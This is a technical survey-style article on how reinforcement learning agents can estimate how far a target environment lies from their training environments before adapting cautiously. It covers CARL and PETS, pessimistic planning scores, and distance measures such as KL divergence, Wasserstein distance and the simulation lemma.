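# Estimating how far a target environment lies from training before adapting a reinforcement learning agent to it

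## Cautious adaptation and the settings it must choose

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. For example, an agent balancing a pole on a cart observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's tilt, pushes the cart left or right, and earns reward for as long as the pole stays up. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the sum of its rewards over an episode (one run from a starting state to an end) is its return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return. A policy's return depends on the environment's dynamics, the rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A long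 pole has different dynamics from a short one, so a policy that keeps one upright may drop the other.

A reinforcement learning agent makes errors as it learns. In a simulator, these errors waste little more than computing time, so engineers often train agents in simulation before moving them to the real environment, where failures have serious consequences. The target environment rarely matches the training environments exactly, so the agent has to keep learning after the move. How cautiously it should act while it learns depends partly on how far the target lies from any environment it trained in, and it must estimate that distance from very little data or none.

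### Planning with a learned ensemble

To avoid a bad outcome it has not yet experienced, an agent must be able to predict it. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent fits a model of the dynamics to recorded transitions (state, action, next state) and uses the model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead. A well-known weakness of this approach is that a planner that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for self-driving cars, these are the plans that leave the region covered by the training data.

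Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, dealt with this by modelling two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, shrinks with more data. Each of their neural networks captures aleatoric uncertainty by outputting a probability distribution over the next state instead of a single prediction. They capture epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of these networks, five in their experiments, each on its own random resampling of the data. The networks' predictions agree where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

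Their method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), stores no policy at all. The agent plans afresh at every time step:

1. It samples a batch of candidate action sequences, each reaching a fixed number of steps ahead.
2. For each sequence it simulates a set of particles, 20 in the 2018 experiments. A particle is one possible future. It starts at the present state, takes a random draw from one network's predicted distribution to get the next state, and repeats this to the end of the sequence.
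3. It adds up the predicted rewards along each particle and averages over the particles. The average is the score of the sequence.
4. It samples new sequences close to the best ones, scores those, and so narrows the search over several rounds.
5. It executes only the first action of the winning sequence, records what happened, and returns to step 1 from the new state.

A poor prediction about the twentieth step can still mislead the agent, but because it commits to one action at a time, it has nineteen earlier steps at which to catch the error. Chua and colleagues also describe a variant in which each particle stays with the same network throughout. The spread among one network's particles then measures randomness, and the spread between the networks' averages measures ignorance.

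In 2018 tests on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading methods that learn without a dynamics model. Ensembles of probabilistic networks beat single networks and ensembles of deterministic ones on every task except cart-pole. Chua and colleagues also warn that a probabilistic network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on inputs outside its training distribution. An agent in an unfamiliar environment is likely to produce such inputs.

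### Safety-critical adaptation

PETS learns a single environment and does nothing to discourage the agent from crashing as it learns. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) sets a different task, called safety-critical adaptation, in which the agent should reach a high return quickly and with few catastrophes. A catastrophe occurs when the agent enters a state that the designers have defined in advance as a serious failure, such as a car touching the edge of the road. The task has two phases. In pretraining, the agent practises in a variety of environments where safety is no concern, and a catastrophe generally does not end the episode. In adaptation, it enters one target environment, usually outside the range of its training, where a catastrophe ends the episode at once. Zhang and colleagues compare the adapting agent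 to an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly and takes wide turns until she is used to the brakes and steering.

Their method for this task is CARL, Cautious Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning. Suppose a variable z, such as the length of a pole or the width of a car, fixes both the dynamics of each environment and which of its states are unsafe. At the start of each pretraining episode, the algorithm draws a z at random and hides it from the agent. (Murphy calls a family of environments with a hidden fixed parameter a contextual Markov decision process.) A single ensemble has to predict transitions in all of these environments without being given z, so its predictions spread out to cover the range of poles or cars seen in pretraining. This spread, represented as a set of particles, reflects uncertainty about the environment, and a planner can use it to choose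 actions pessimistically.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by plotting the ensemble's predictions for one fixed sequence of steering commands at successive stages of pretraining, next to the true paths of cars of several widths. As pretraining went on, the set of predicted paths moved closer to the set of true ones.

During pretraining the agent takes the plan with the best average score, as in PETS, and it becomes cautious only in the second phase. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, divides CARL the same way, into pretraining that ignores risk and fine-tuning on the target with risk-averse actions. In the target environment the agent runs the same planning loop with a more pessimistic score, records each transition, and refits the ensemble on the old and new data together, because Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the pretraining data made adaptation more stable. As target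 data accumulate, the predictions should narrow and the worst particles should come to resemble the rest, so some of the caution wears off without any change in the settings.

### Two ways of being pessimistic

Write rⁱ for the predicted return of particle i and N for the number of particles. The ordinary PETS score of a plan is the average

R = (r¹ + r² + … + rᴺ) / N.

CARL (Reward), the version that guards against low returns, replaces it with

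R_γ = (sum of rⁱ over the worst 100 − γ percent of the particles) / N.

The caution parameter γ is the percentage of predicted outcomes, starting from the best, that the score leaves out. At γ = 0 the score equals R, and at γ = 50 only the worse half of the predicted outcomes counts. Textbooks, including Murphy's, usually use γ for the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, but the two are unrelated. The score is similar to conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages over a chosen percentage of the worst cases. It requires no information beyond the reward. If driving into a wall leads to a low return, the agent will tend to avoid walls even if nobody has labelled them.

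Sometimes reward and safety come apart, though. A car that cuts a corner with two wheels on the curb may reach its goal sooner and collect more reward. For such cases CARL (State) needs pretraining environments that label each state as safe or unsafe. The ensemble learns to predict the label along with the next state, and the planner uses the score

R_λ = R − λg.

Here g is the predicted amount of catastrophe in the plan, and the penalty weight λ sets how much it counts. To compute g, take each step of the plan in turn and ask every model in the ensemble for its probability of a catastrophe at that step. A model whose probability exceeds a threshold β casts one vote. Divide the votes by the number of models, and add up the results over all H steps of the plan:

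g = Σ (over steps 1 to H) of [models with predicted probability above β] / [models in the ensemble].

Suppose five models predict a catastrophe at some step with probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, two of these exceed β, so the step adds 0.4 to g. With β = 0.25, three do and it adds 0.6. With β = 0.75, none do and the step counts as perfectly safe. Zhang and colleagues call g a probability, but over 25 steps the sum can reach 25, so it is better read as a predicted number of catastrophic steps.

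They set β to 0.5 by rule of thumb and λ to 10,000 times the number of models, a value they describe as arbitrarily high. The number of models then cancels out, and each vote lowers the plan's score by 10,000. The best return CARL later reached over a whole half-cheetah episode was about 1,400, so the agent in effect picks the plan with the fewest votes and uses reward only to break ties.

Qu and colleagues use the same general approach as CARL in their November 2026 work on driving. They rank candidate manoeuvres by predicted return minus a penalty on predicted collisions, execute the first action of the top-ranked one, and refine the model on the car's own driving. Their collision penalty has a fixed bound, whereas CARL's grows with the number of votes.

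### An example with ten particles

Suppose the ensemble produces ten particles for each of two plans. Plan A returns 100 in seven of its particles and 10 in the other three, while Plan B returns 60 in all ten.

| γ | Particles that count | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all ten | 73 | 60 | A |
| 30 | worst seven | 43 | 42 | A |
| 50 | worst five | 23 | 30 | B |
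| 70 | worst three | 3 | 18 | B |

At γ = 0 the agent takes the gamble, because 73 beats 60. At γ = 70 only plan A's three bad futures count, 3 × 10 / 10 = 3, against 3 × 60 / 10 = 18 for plan B. (Plan B's particles all tie. Read literally, the "less than or equal" in the published formula would keep all ten of them and give plan B a score of 60. The figures above keep exactly the worst three, five or seven.)

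The right choice depends on how reliable the seven-to-three split is. If it is accurate, plan A is worth 73 on average, and an agent with γ at 70 loses an average of 13 points each time it faces the choice. But plan A is worth less than plan B once the true chance of the bad outcome passes 44 percent, and the ensemble's estimate is 30 percent. An error of 14 percentage points might be unlikely in an environment much like the training ones, but it would not be surprising in a very different one. This is the clearest reason for tying γ to distance. The further the target lies from training, the less reliable the proportions among the particles are, and the more sense it makes to ignore the good particles.

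### What the 2020 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested CARL in four simulated settings. In three of them, they could move the target gradually away from the training range by changing one physical quantity.

| Setting | What varied | Training range | Targets | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | length of the pole | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | pole below the cart, or cart off the rail |
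| Duckietown (right turn in a car) | width of the car | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.2 | contact with the edge of the road |
| Half-cheetah | which joint is disabled | all but one joint | front foot disabled | head on the floor |
| Baoding (robot hand turning two balls in its palm) | size of the balls | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255, 0.0265, 0.0275, 0.028, 0.0285, 0.029 | a dropped ball |

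PETS could not solve the ball task, so for that task the researchers built CARL on PDDM, a planner whose dynamics models are deterministic. For CARL (Reward) they set γ = 50 in every setting, again by rule of thumb. The most informative comparison is with MB + Finetune, which had the same pretraining and the same refitting in the target but chose the plan with the best average, so any difference in their results is due to caution. The researchers also ran two methods from 2017. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains the agent against an opponent that disturbs its movements, and a meta-learning method trains an agent to adapt fast. Both got more pretraining than CARL, and the meta-learning method got up to 1,500 times as many episodes.

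In cart-pole and Duckietown, CARL (State) did slightly worse than the other methods inside the training range but outperformed them as the target moved further outside it. At a car width of 0.2, twice the training maximum, only CARL (State) completed the turn, while the others hit the road's edge in nearly every episode. The CARL car drove more slowly, swung wide, and sometimes backed up and finished the turn on a second try.

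The cart-pole results illustrate that pessimistic scoring can only delay a catastrophe when no available plan is safe. With poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly every method, including the cautious ones, failed in nearly every episode, though CARL kept the pole up longer before failing and so earned higher returns. At length 2.5, both versions of CARL reached best returns above 70, and no other method improved much.

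Of the two forms of caution, CARL (State) did better. On half-cheetah it reached a return of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for MB + Finetune and 750 for CARL (Reward). It also dropped the balls less often than MB + Finetune at all six sizes and earned more reward at five. CARL (Reward) dropped them more often than the version with no caution. Ignoring the more favorable half of its predictions made CARL (Reward) worse at the task and no safer.

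Zhang and colleagues also tried voting thresholds (β) of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Across the four settings together, they found no clear relation between the threshold and the number of catastrophes, although a lower threshold makes a vote easier to trigger and so would be expected to prevent more of them. The three values did about equally well in cart-pole and with the balls. In Duckietown, the car often refused to make the turn at all at 0.25, and while avoiding the nearest edge it sometimes ran into another that it had not met in training. When the car was wider than in training, it hit the edges most often at 0.75. Yet inside the training range, 0.75 gave the best results in both Duckietown and cart-pole, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to there being less need for caution in familiar environments. This is a small piece of evidence that the best threshold depends on the target environment.

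Later work measured the effects of caution more clearly. *Pay Attention to How You Drive* (2023) compares two planners on 1,000 simulated off-road vehicles, each of which drove one track five times and adapted its model at every step. The planner that weighed bad outcomes more heavily broke a constraint 0.015 times per run on average. The planner that ignored the uncertainty broke one 0.49 times per run, and adaptation alone reduced this rate only slightly, from 0.59 on the first run to 0.45 on the last. However, the planner that ignored the uncertainty finished its laps significantly faster. An agent that always plans for the worst will give up performance unnecessarily in environments where the worst is unlikely.

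### A combined score and a rule for setting it

CARL leaves a designer with two kinds of caution and several numbers to choose. The 2020 paper fixed them once for all targets, near or far. CARL-blog, a course project at TU Berlin from the winter semester of 2022/23, proposed to merge the two versions into one score and to set it by distance. The combined score is

R_γ,λ₂ = R_γ − λ₂λg.

The first term is the pessimistic return of CARL (Reward) and the second is the catastrophe penalty of CARL (State). The multiplier λ₂ rescales λ, the penalty weight used by Zhang and colleagues, so λ₂ = 1 leaves the penalty unchanged and λ₂ = 2 doubles it. The proposed rule adjusts λ₂ and γ after the first round of adaptation, based on an estimate of how far out of distribution the target is. It raises λ₂ and sets γ to 0 if the target seems close to training, and lowers λ₂ and raises γ if the target seems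 further away.

Under this rule, an agent adapting to a nearby target should penalize predicted catastrophes heavily and average returns as usual, while one adapting to a distant target should be pessimistic about returns and give the catastrophe predictor less weight. This makes some sense because the predictor learned about catastrophes in the training environments and may be wrong about unfamiliar ones. But the rule is based only on cart-pole experiments with a single run for each setting, and it fits poorly with the 2020 results, where CARL (State) was the strongest version in the most distant Duckietown and ball tasks.

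The combined score also has a flaw. Zhang and colleagues describe R_γ as the mean of the worst outcomes, but their formula divides by all N particles instead of the number it keeps. This makes no difference when return alone ranks the plans, because every plan's score shrinks by the same factor. But when the score includes a penalty, raising γ shrinks the return term and not the penalty, so the penalty gains relative weight.

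Changing γ alters the rate at which the agent trades return against risk, so it can change which plan the agent prefers even when neither plan's return is uncertain. For example, plan C returns 80 in all ten particles and carries a penalty λ₂λg of 15. Plan D returns 60 in all ten and carries no penalty. At γ = 0 the agent prefers C, by 65 to 60. At γ = 70 the return terms drop to 24 and 18 while the penalty stays at 15, so the agent prefers D, by 18 to 9.

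The size of the effect is easy to work out. Since R_γ equals (1 − γ/100) times the true mean of the particles it keeps, the combined score ranks plans exactly as that mean would with a penalty multiplier of

λ₂ / (1 − γ/100).

The effective multiplier is twice λ₂ at γ = 50, three and a third times λ₂ at γ = 70, and ten times λ₂ at γ = 90. If a designer follows the proposed rule for a distant target by halving λ₂ from 1 to 0.5 and raising γ from 0 to 50, the weight of the penalty doesn't change. If γ rises to 70 instead, the penalty grows by two thirds, although the point of lowering λ₂ was to shrink it. At CARL's original λ this distortion would seldom show, because a single vote outweighs any plausible return. It matters once λ is low enough for the two terms to compete, which is also when tuning them becomes worthwhile. Dividing by the number of particles kept removes the problem, because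 λ₂ alone then sets the weight of the penalty and γ only determines which particles are kept.

Even with that repair, the rule cannot be applied as it stands. It prescribes different actions for close and far targets, but it includes no measure of distance, no method of estimating it, and no threshold between close and far. The estimate must also be made before the first round of adaptation, because a later one cannot protect the agent during that round, when it has the least information about the target.

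*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap as CARL, although it offers a guarantee rather than a rule of thumb. Under stated assumptions, its method keeps expected cost below a fixed limit throughout learning, with high probability. The agent draws a set of possible dynamics models and accepts only a policy that satisfies the limit in every one of them. One of the assumptions is a known bound B on the mismatch between the prior model, which may come from a simulator, and the true dynamics of the target. If B is too small, the true dynamics may lie outside the set that the guarantee covers. If B is too large, there may be no policy that is safe under all the dynamics it admits, and the method cannot start. Vignola and colleagues say that their framework works with any source of prior knowledge as long as a meaningful bound on the discrepancy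 is available, but whoever deploys the agent has to find that bound.

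## What it means for an environment to be far from training

Estimating how far a target environment lies from training requires first choosing what to measure, such as the distance between physical parameters, the distance between dynamics, or the loss of return. Suppose an agent has learned to balance poles of length 0.4 to 0.8 and now meets one of length 1.0. The physical parameters differ because the new pole is 0.2 longer than the longest one in training. The dynamics differ because the same push sends the new pole to a different next state. The trained policy may also drop the new pole more often, which would lower its return.

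One of the three can be large while another is small. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) use "reality gap" for the difference between a simulator and the real environment, and "performance gap" for the difference in one policy's return between the two. They point out that a policy can lose little return across a large reality gap if it is robust to the particular differences, so a simulator need not copy reality exactly.

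### Distance in physical parameters

The simplest measure compares the numbers that an engineer enters into the simulator. Raw differences are hard to compare across tasks, since a change of 0.1 is modest for a pole and enormous for a ball of size 0.026. Dividing by the width of the training range puts them on one scale:

distance = (gap between the target value and the nearest end of the training range) / (width of the training range).

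A target inside the range has distance 0. CARL's other targets come out as follows.

| Setting | Training range | Width of range | Targets outside it, with distance in widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 (0.25), 1.0 (0.5), 1.5 (1.75), 2.0 (3), 2.5 (4.25) |
| Duckietown | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.125 (0.5), 0.15 (1), 0.175 (1.5), 0.2 (2) |
| Baoding | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.0255 (0.5), 0.0275 (0.5), 0.028 (1), 0.0285 (1.5), 0.029 (2) |

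Environments at similar distances on this scale can differ in difficulty. Nearly every method failed with the pole of length 1.5, which lies 1.75 range widths outside its training range. The car of width 0.2 lies slightly further out, at 2 range widths, yet CARL (State) could still make the turn, and Zhang and colleagues report that its collision rate fell as it adapted.

One reason is that the width of the range is the designer's choice. The largest ball and the widest car both lie 2 widths out, but the ball is only 7 percent bigger than the biggest one in training, while the car is twice as wide. If Zhang and colleagues had trained on balls from 0.024 to 0.027, the largest ball would lie two thirds of a width outside, although neither the ball nor the hand would have changed. (The agent would have changed, because it would have practised on more varied balls. That is the best argument for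 dividing by the width at all.)

Dynamics also respond unevenly to changes in a parameter. A slightly tilted pole tips over at a rate proportional to one over the square root of its length. Lengthening it from 0.8 to 1.2 slows the fall by 18 percent, but lengthening it from 2.0 to 2.4 slows it by only 9 percent. The car's width acts more like a threshold. Extra width has little effect while the car clears the corner, but ends the episode once it doesn't. Width also changes which positions count as catastrophic, so the task can be harder for a wider car even where it moves exactly as before.

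With several parameters, the designer must also decide how to combine them, and changes in two of them may cancel out. A car with twice the mass and twice the engine force accelerates as before, even though both parameters have doubled. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, faced a demanding version of this problem in drug manufacturing. They knew the form of the dynamics from biochemistry but had to estimate up to 40 parameters, in a field where a data set often holds no more than 10 to 20 samples. They warn that the dynamics may be highly sensitive to the parameter values, and they measure the discrepancy between model and process by its effect on discounted reward.

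Parameter distance is still the right measure for tests inside a simulator, where the experimenter changes one parameter at a time and knows its value. In a real target environment, the agent usually doesn't know which parameters have changed or what their values are.

### A wider range or a new factor

Each distance in the table is for a factor that varied in training. A target may also differ in something that training held constant, such as the friction of the cart's rail. The training range for friction then has zero width, so the formula can't be used to calculate a distance.

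The two cases also affect the ensemble differently. A pole of length 1.0 should fall just beyond the spread of predictions that CARL's networks learned from shorter poles, in a direction along which outcomes varied during training. Nothing in training taught the networks to spread their predictions over friction. On a sticky rail, all five may make similar wrong predictions, and planning around the worst particles gives no protection if none of the particles resembles the true outcome.

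Real target environments contain many factors that simulators leave out. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish wrong parameter values from effects that the simulator does not model, such as wear and heat. In one of their examples, battery voltage drops under load and with age, which lowers the maximum torque a joint can deliver. Simulators rarely include this, so a policy trained with full torque commands movements that the robot cannot make.

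Half-cheetah, with its held-out joint, falls between the two cases. The agent trained on the same kind of change, but in other joints. Joints have no natural order, so distance can't be divided by the width of a training range.

A change in a factor that was fixed during training can also look like a change in one that varied. Halving gravity slows a short pole's fall exactly as much as doubling its length does, so a pole of length 0.4 in half gravity falls like a pole of length 0.8 in normal gravity, which is at the edge of the training range. The two poles behave differently only when the cart pushes them, because length affects how a pole responds to a push and gravity does not. An agent that only watched the pole fall would judge the target familiar, so it may need to run experiments to find out which factor changed.

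### Distance between dynamics

Comparing the dynamics directly does not require identifying the factor that changed. For a given state and action, let P(s′) be the probability of next state s′ in training and Q(s′) its probability in the target. Three measures of the difference between P and Q are common.

- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s′) − Q(s′)|. It runs from 0 to 1.
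- KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, over next states drawn from one of the distributions: KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s′) log [Q(s′) / P(s′)]. It runs from 0 to infinity, and swapping P and Q changes it.
- Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn P into Q: W(P, Q) = min E[distance(x, y)], where the minimum is over all ways of pairing draws x from P with draws y from Q.

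Suppose a command moves a cart to the 1-metre mark, but the wheels sometimes slip and leave it 5 centimetres short. They slip with probability 0.1 in training and 0.2 in the target environment. If P is the distribution of the cart's final position in training and Q is the distribution in the target, the total variation distance between them is 0.1, KL(Q‖P) is 0.044 and KL(P‖Q) is 0.037. The Wasserstein distance is half a centimetre, because turning P into Q means moving a tenth of the probability by 5 centimetres.

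Without randomness, the cart always stops at 1.00 metres in training, at 1.01 metres in one target and at 2.00 metres in another. Total variation is 1 for both targets, because the cart stops at 1.00 metres with probability 1 in training and 0 in either target. KL is infinite for both, because each target reaches a state that has zero probability in training. Both measures are at their maximum whenever the stopping points differ, so they can detect a change but not measure its size. Wasserstein distance is 1 centimetre for the nearer target and 1 metre for the other.

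This matters for CARL because the standard cart-pole simulator is deterministic. CARL's networks predict Gaussian distributions, so the KL between their predictions is finite, but its size depends heavily on the predicted noise. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance m apart, KL is m²/(2σ²). If the means are 1 centimetre apart, KL is 0.5 when σ is 1 centimetre and 50 when σ is 1 millimetre. The Wasserstein distance is 1 centimetre in both cases.

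Wasserstein distance requires a definition of distance between states. A cart-pole state mixes metres, radians and speeds, and rescaling any of them changes the result. Wasserstein distance also does not account for consequences, so a car that stops a centimetre short of the road's edge counts as close to one that touches it.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, compare these options for judging a simulator. They recommend KL in general, because it limits the error in predicted return and standard model fitting already minimises it. Classifiers can also estimate KL from samples. For continuous or high-dimensional states, they recommend Wasserstein distance because it is more robust to estimation noise.

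All three formulas compare two environments at a single state and action. To get a single distance, one must take either the worst case or an average over states and actions. With many training environments, one must also choose whether to measure distance to the nearest one or to their mixture. For example, a cart-pole environment with a pole of length 0.6 is at distance zero from the nearest training environment but not from the mixture.

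A more basic objection is that dynamics can differ in ways that don't affect the task. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator without the static is far from the real room by any measure that compares full next states, yet every policy that ignores the screen earns the same return in both.

Bisimulation metrics deal with this by building reward into the distance. Write δ for the discount factor, a number just below 1 (γ already stands for CARL's caution parameter). The distance d between a training state s and a target state t is then

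d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + δ W(P(·|s, a), Q(·|t, a)) },

where W is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the distance between states. Two states are close if they pay similar rewards and lead to states that are close in the same sense. The static drops out, and so does the problem of comparing metres with radians. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, note that such metrics can even compare environments with entirely different state spaces. But the formula requires the rewards and dynamics for every action in every state of both environments, and an agent that has just arrived in the target has nothing like that.

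Visús, García and Fernández (2021) survey many other distances in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* and find that researchers have linked them mostly to transfer learning, which reuses knowledge from source tasks that are "close enough" to a new one. A later example is *A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning* (2024). A distance used to pick the most similar of several source tasks only has to rank them correctly. Using a distance to set how cautious an agent should be is harder, because the size of the number also matters.

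### Loss of return

The third measure asks how much worse the agent does. For a policy π,

loss(π) = (expected return of π in training) − (expected return of π in the target).

Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of this difference. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, keep the sign, which is better for judging how much caution is needed, because a target easier than training calls for none. They also trace the loss to differences in observations, actions and rewards as well as dynamics. For example, a real motor responds after a delay, while most simulators carry out an action at once. Loss of return includes the effects of all these differences, so they don't have to be listed individually.

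Holding the policy fixed is important because comparing the best possible return in each environment would miss obvious differences. If the target environment reverses a car's steering, the best possible return stays the same, but the trained policy drives off the road. Dann and colleagues rank notions of closeness from strongest to weakest. If two environments produce similar trajectories under every policy, their one-step dynamics match wherever those policies go. If the one-step dynamics match, every policy earns a similar return in both environments. If every policy earns a similar return, the best possible returns are also similar. The reverse implications generally fail.

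Expected loss is the measure closest to what an agent needs to know when choosing its caution settings, but the agent can't measure it without running the policy in the target, which is the dangerous step. Return can also hide failures, so the expected number of catastrophes should be measured separately. Both problems are reasons to ask how much an agent can learn in advance from a difference in dynamics.

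### The simulation lemma

A result called the simulation lemma gives an upper bound for this. It goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Lobel and Parr explain that it was originally used in exploration to relate an agent's errors in predicting return to how often it had tried each action in each state.

Fix a policy. Let r(s) be its expected reward in state s, between 0 and 1, and let P(s′|s) and Q(s′|s) be the probabilities of moving from s to s′ under that policy in training and in the target. The expected discounted return from s is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from wherever the agent lands:

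V(s) = r(s) + δ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′) in training,

U(s) = r(s) + δ Σ Q(s′|s) U(s′) in the target.

Subtract the second equation from the first, then add and subtract δ Σ P(s′|s) U(s′):

V(s) − U(s) = δ Σ P(s′|s) [V(s′) − U(s′)] + δ Σ [P(s′|s) − Q(s′|s)] U(s′).

Let D be the largest difference between V and U at any state. The first sum is an average of such differences, so its term is at most δD. In the second, U lies between 0 and 1/(1 − δ), the return from earning the maximum reward forever. If the total variation between P and Q is at most ε everywhere, moving that much probability can change the average of U by at most ε/(1 − δ). Therefore D ≤ δD + δε/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

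D ≤ δε / (1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The highest possible return is 100, so a one-percent difference in the dynamics is enough to make the guarantee almost worthless.

The bound is somewhat too pessimistic. It lets the target misplace a fresh one percent of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ remains after t steps. From this they derive

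D ≤ 1/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − ε)),

which comes to about 49.7 in the same example. No better bound is possible under these assumptions, because an environment with two states reaches it exactly. In training, the agent stays in a state that pays 1 forever. In the target, it has a 1 percent chance at each step of falling into a state that pays 0 and has no exit.

That example resembles a crash, and the overlap argument applies directly to catastrophes. If the target differs from training by a total variation of 0.01 at every step and a catastrophe is permanent, the probability of a catastrophe within 25 steps can rise by up to 22 percentage points. CARL uses a planning horizon of that length in cart-pole and Duckietown. Over 200 steps, the probability can rise by up to 87 percentage points. A small distance per step is therefore reassuring only if it is much smaller than 1 divided by the number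 of steps.

The lemma is useless for deterministic dynamics because total variation is 1 wherever the next states differ, however slightly. If they differ everywhere, the original bound is 9,900 and the improved one is 99, where the maximum possible is 100.

*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound for smooth environments that grows with the size of the shift. Suppose the target shifts every next state by at most ζ. After t steps, the training and target paths are at most ζ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1) apart, where ν is the largest factor by which a small deviation can grow in one step. The loss of return is then at most the discounted sum of these gaps, multiplied by the rate at which reward changes with state. With a shift of 1 millimetre per step, the bound on the gap after 25 steps is about 9 millimetres if ν is 0.9 and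 98 millimetres if ν is 1.1.

In 128-step episodes of a simulated linear system, Wang and colleagues also found that a lasting shift in dynamics widened the gap in reward far more than a shift in the starting state. As the size of the shift went from 1 to 1,000, the gap rose from 11 to 73,300 when the shift affected every transition, but stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 when it affected only the starting state.

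The smoothness assumption is a serious limitation here because catastrophes tend to come from sudden changes, such as a car touching an edge or a ball leaving the palm. The bound also grows as the policy becomes more responsive, because its formula for ν adds the policy's sensitivity to that of the environment, even though quick reactions to tilt keep a pole upright. The bound is better evidence about how errors build up than about the actual loss in a given target environment.

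### Counting only the states a policy visits

The simulation lemma requires ε to cover the worst state in the environment, including states the agent never enters. The derivation itself shows how to improve on this. The equation for V(s) − U(s) has the same difference on its right-hand side, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again turns the difference into a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's own path. Jamieson, in a University of Washington lecture on statistical reinforcement learning, gives this identity in matrix form. Bounding each error as before yields

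|V − U| ≤ δ/(1 − δ)² × (average total variation over the states the policy visits),

where earlier visits count for more. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version with twice the constant.

Suppose the training and target roads have identical dynamics except on a wet patch, where the total variation between them is 0.01. The worst-case bound is 99 for every policy. For a policy that spends 2 percent of its time on the patch, the average total variation is 0.0002 and the bound based on it is about 2. For a policy that spends half its time there, that bound is 49.5. The target road is therefore much further from training for the second policy than for the first.

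The visits can come from either environment, so an agent can use the simulator to find out which states matter before it enters the target. It still has to learn the target's dynamics in those states.

A model's average accuracy is measured under one policy, but an agent that replans at every step can change its behaviour. Dann and colleagues warn that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that an optimiser learns to visit repeatedly. They propose searching for the policy whose return differs most between simulator and reality, and judging the simulator by that difference.

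Something similar is especially necessary for CARL, because its caution settings change where the agent goes. In Duckietown, the most cautious setting sometimes led the car to edges of the road that it had not encountered in training. A distance computed for the ordinary planner may therefore be wrong for the cautious one, so it would be safer to compute the distance for each setting under consideration.

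### The same target for different agents

Two agents can also perceive the same target differently. In *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021) trained agents on four simulated control tasks, using camera images with four different backgrounds, then tested the agents on two new backgrounds. The dynamics were identical throughout, so any distance between dynamics was zero.

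An agent trained with Soft Actor-Critic and randomly cropped images lost much of its return. A second agent, trained with the same basic algorithm plus a penalty for encoding which background was in the image, lost less on all four tasks. When Li and colleagues plotted the agents' internal representations, only the first agent's separated by background. They saw the same pattern with moving video backgrounds, and the first agent's results also varied more between videos.

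Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) reach a matching conclusion theoretically in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. They bound how much return an agent loses when the target environment adds visual distractions and perhaps slightly changes the dynamics. The most important term in the bound is how far the distractions shift the agent's representation of what it sees, not how much they alter the image.

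CARL's driving agent reads the car's coordinates, speed and steering angle instead of a camera image, so backgrounds can't mislead it. But how far a target environment is from its training still depends on the range of cars it practised with and the route it plans to drive. An estimate made for one agent therefore can't simply be used to decide how cautious another should be, even in the same environment.

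## Gathering evidence from the target and identifying what has changed

Estimating distance requires evidence about the target, and collecting that evidence can cause the failures the estimate is meant to help prevent. Designers therefore have reason to start with the evidence that is safest to collect.

### Evidence in order of risk

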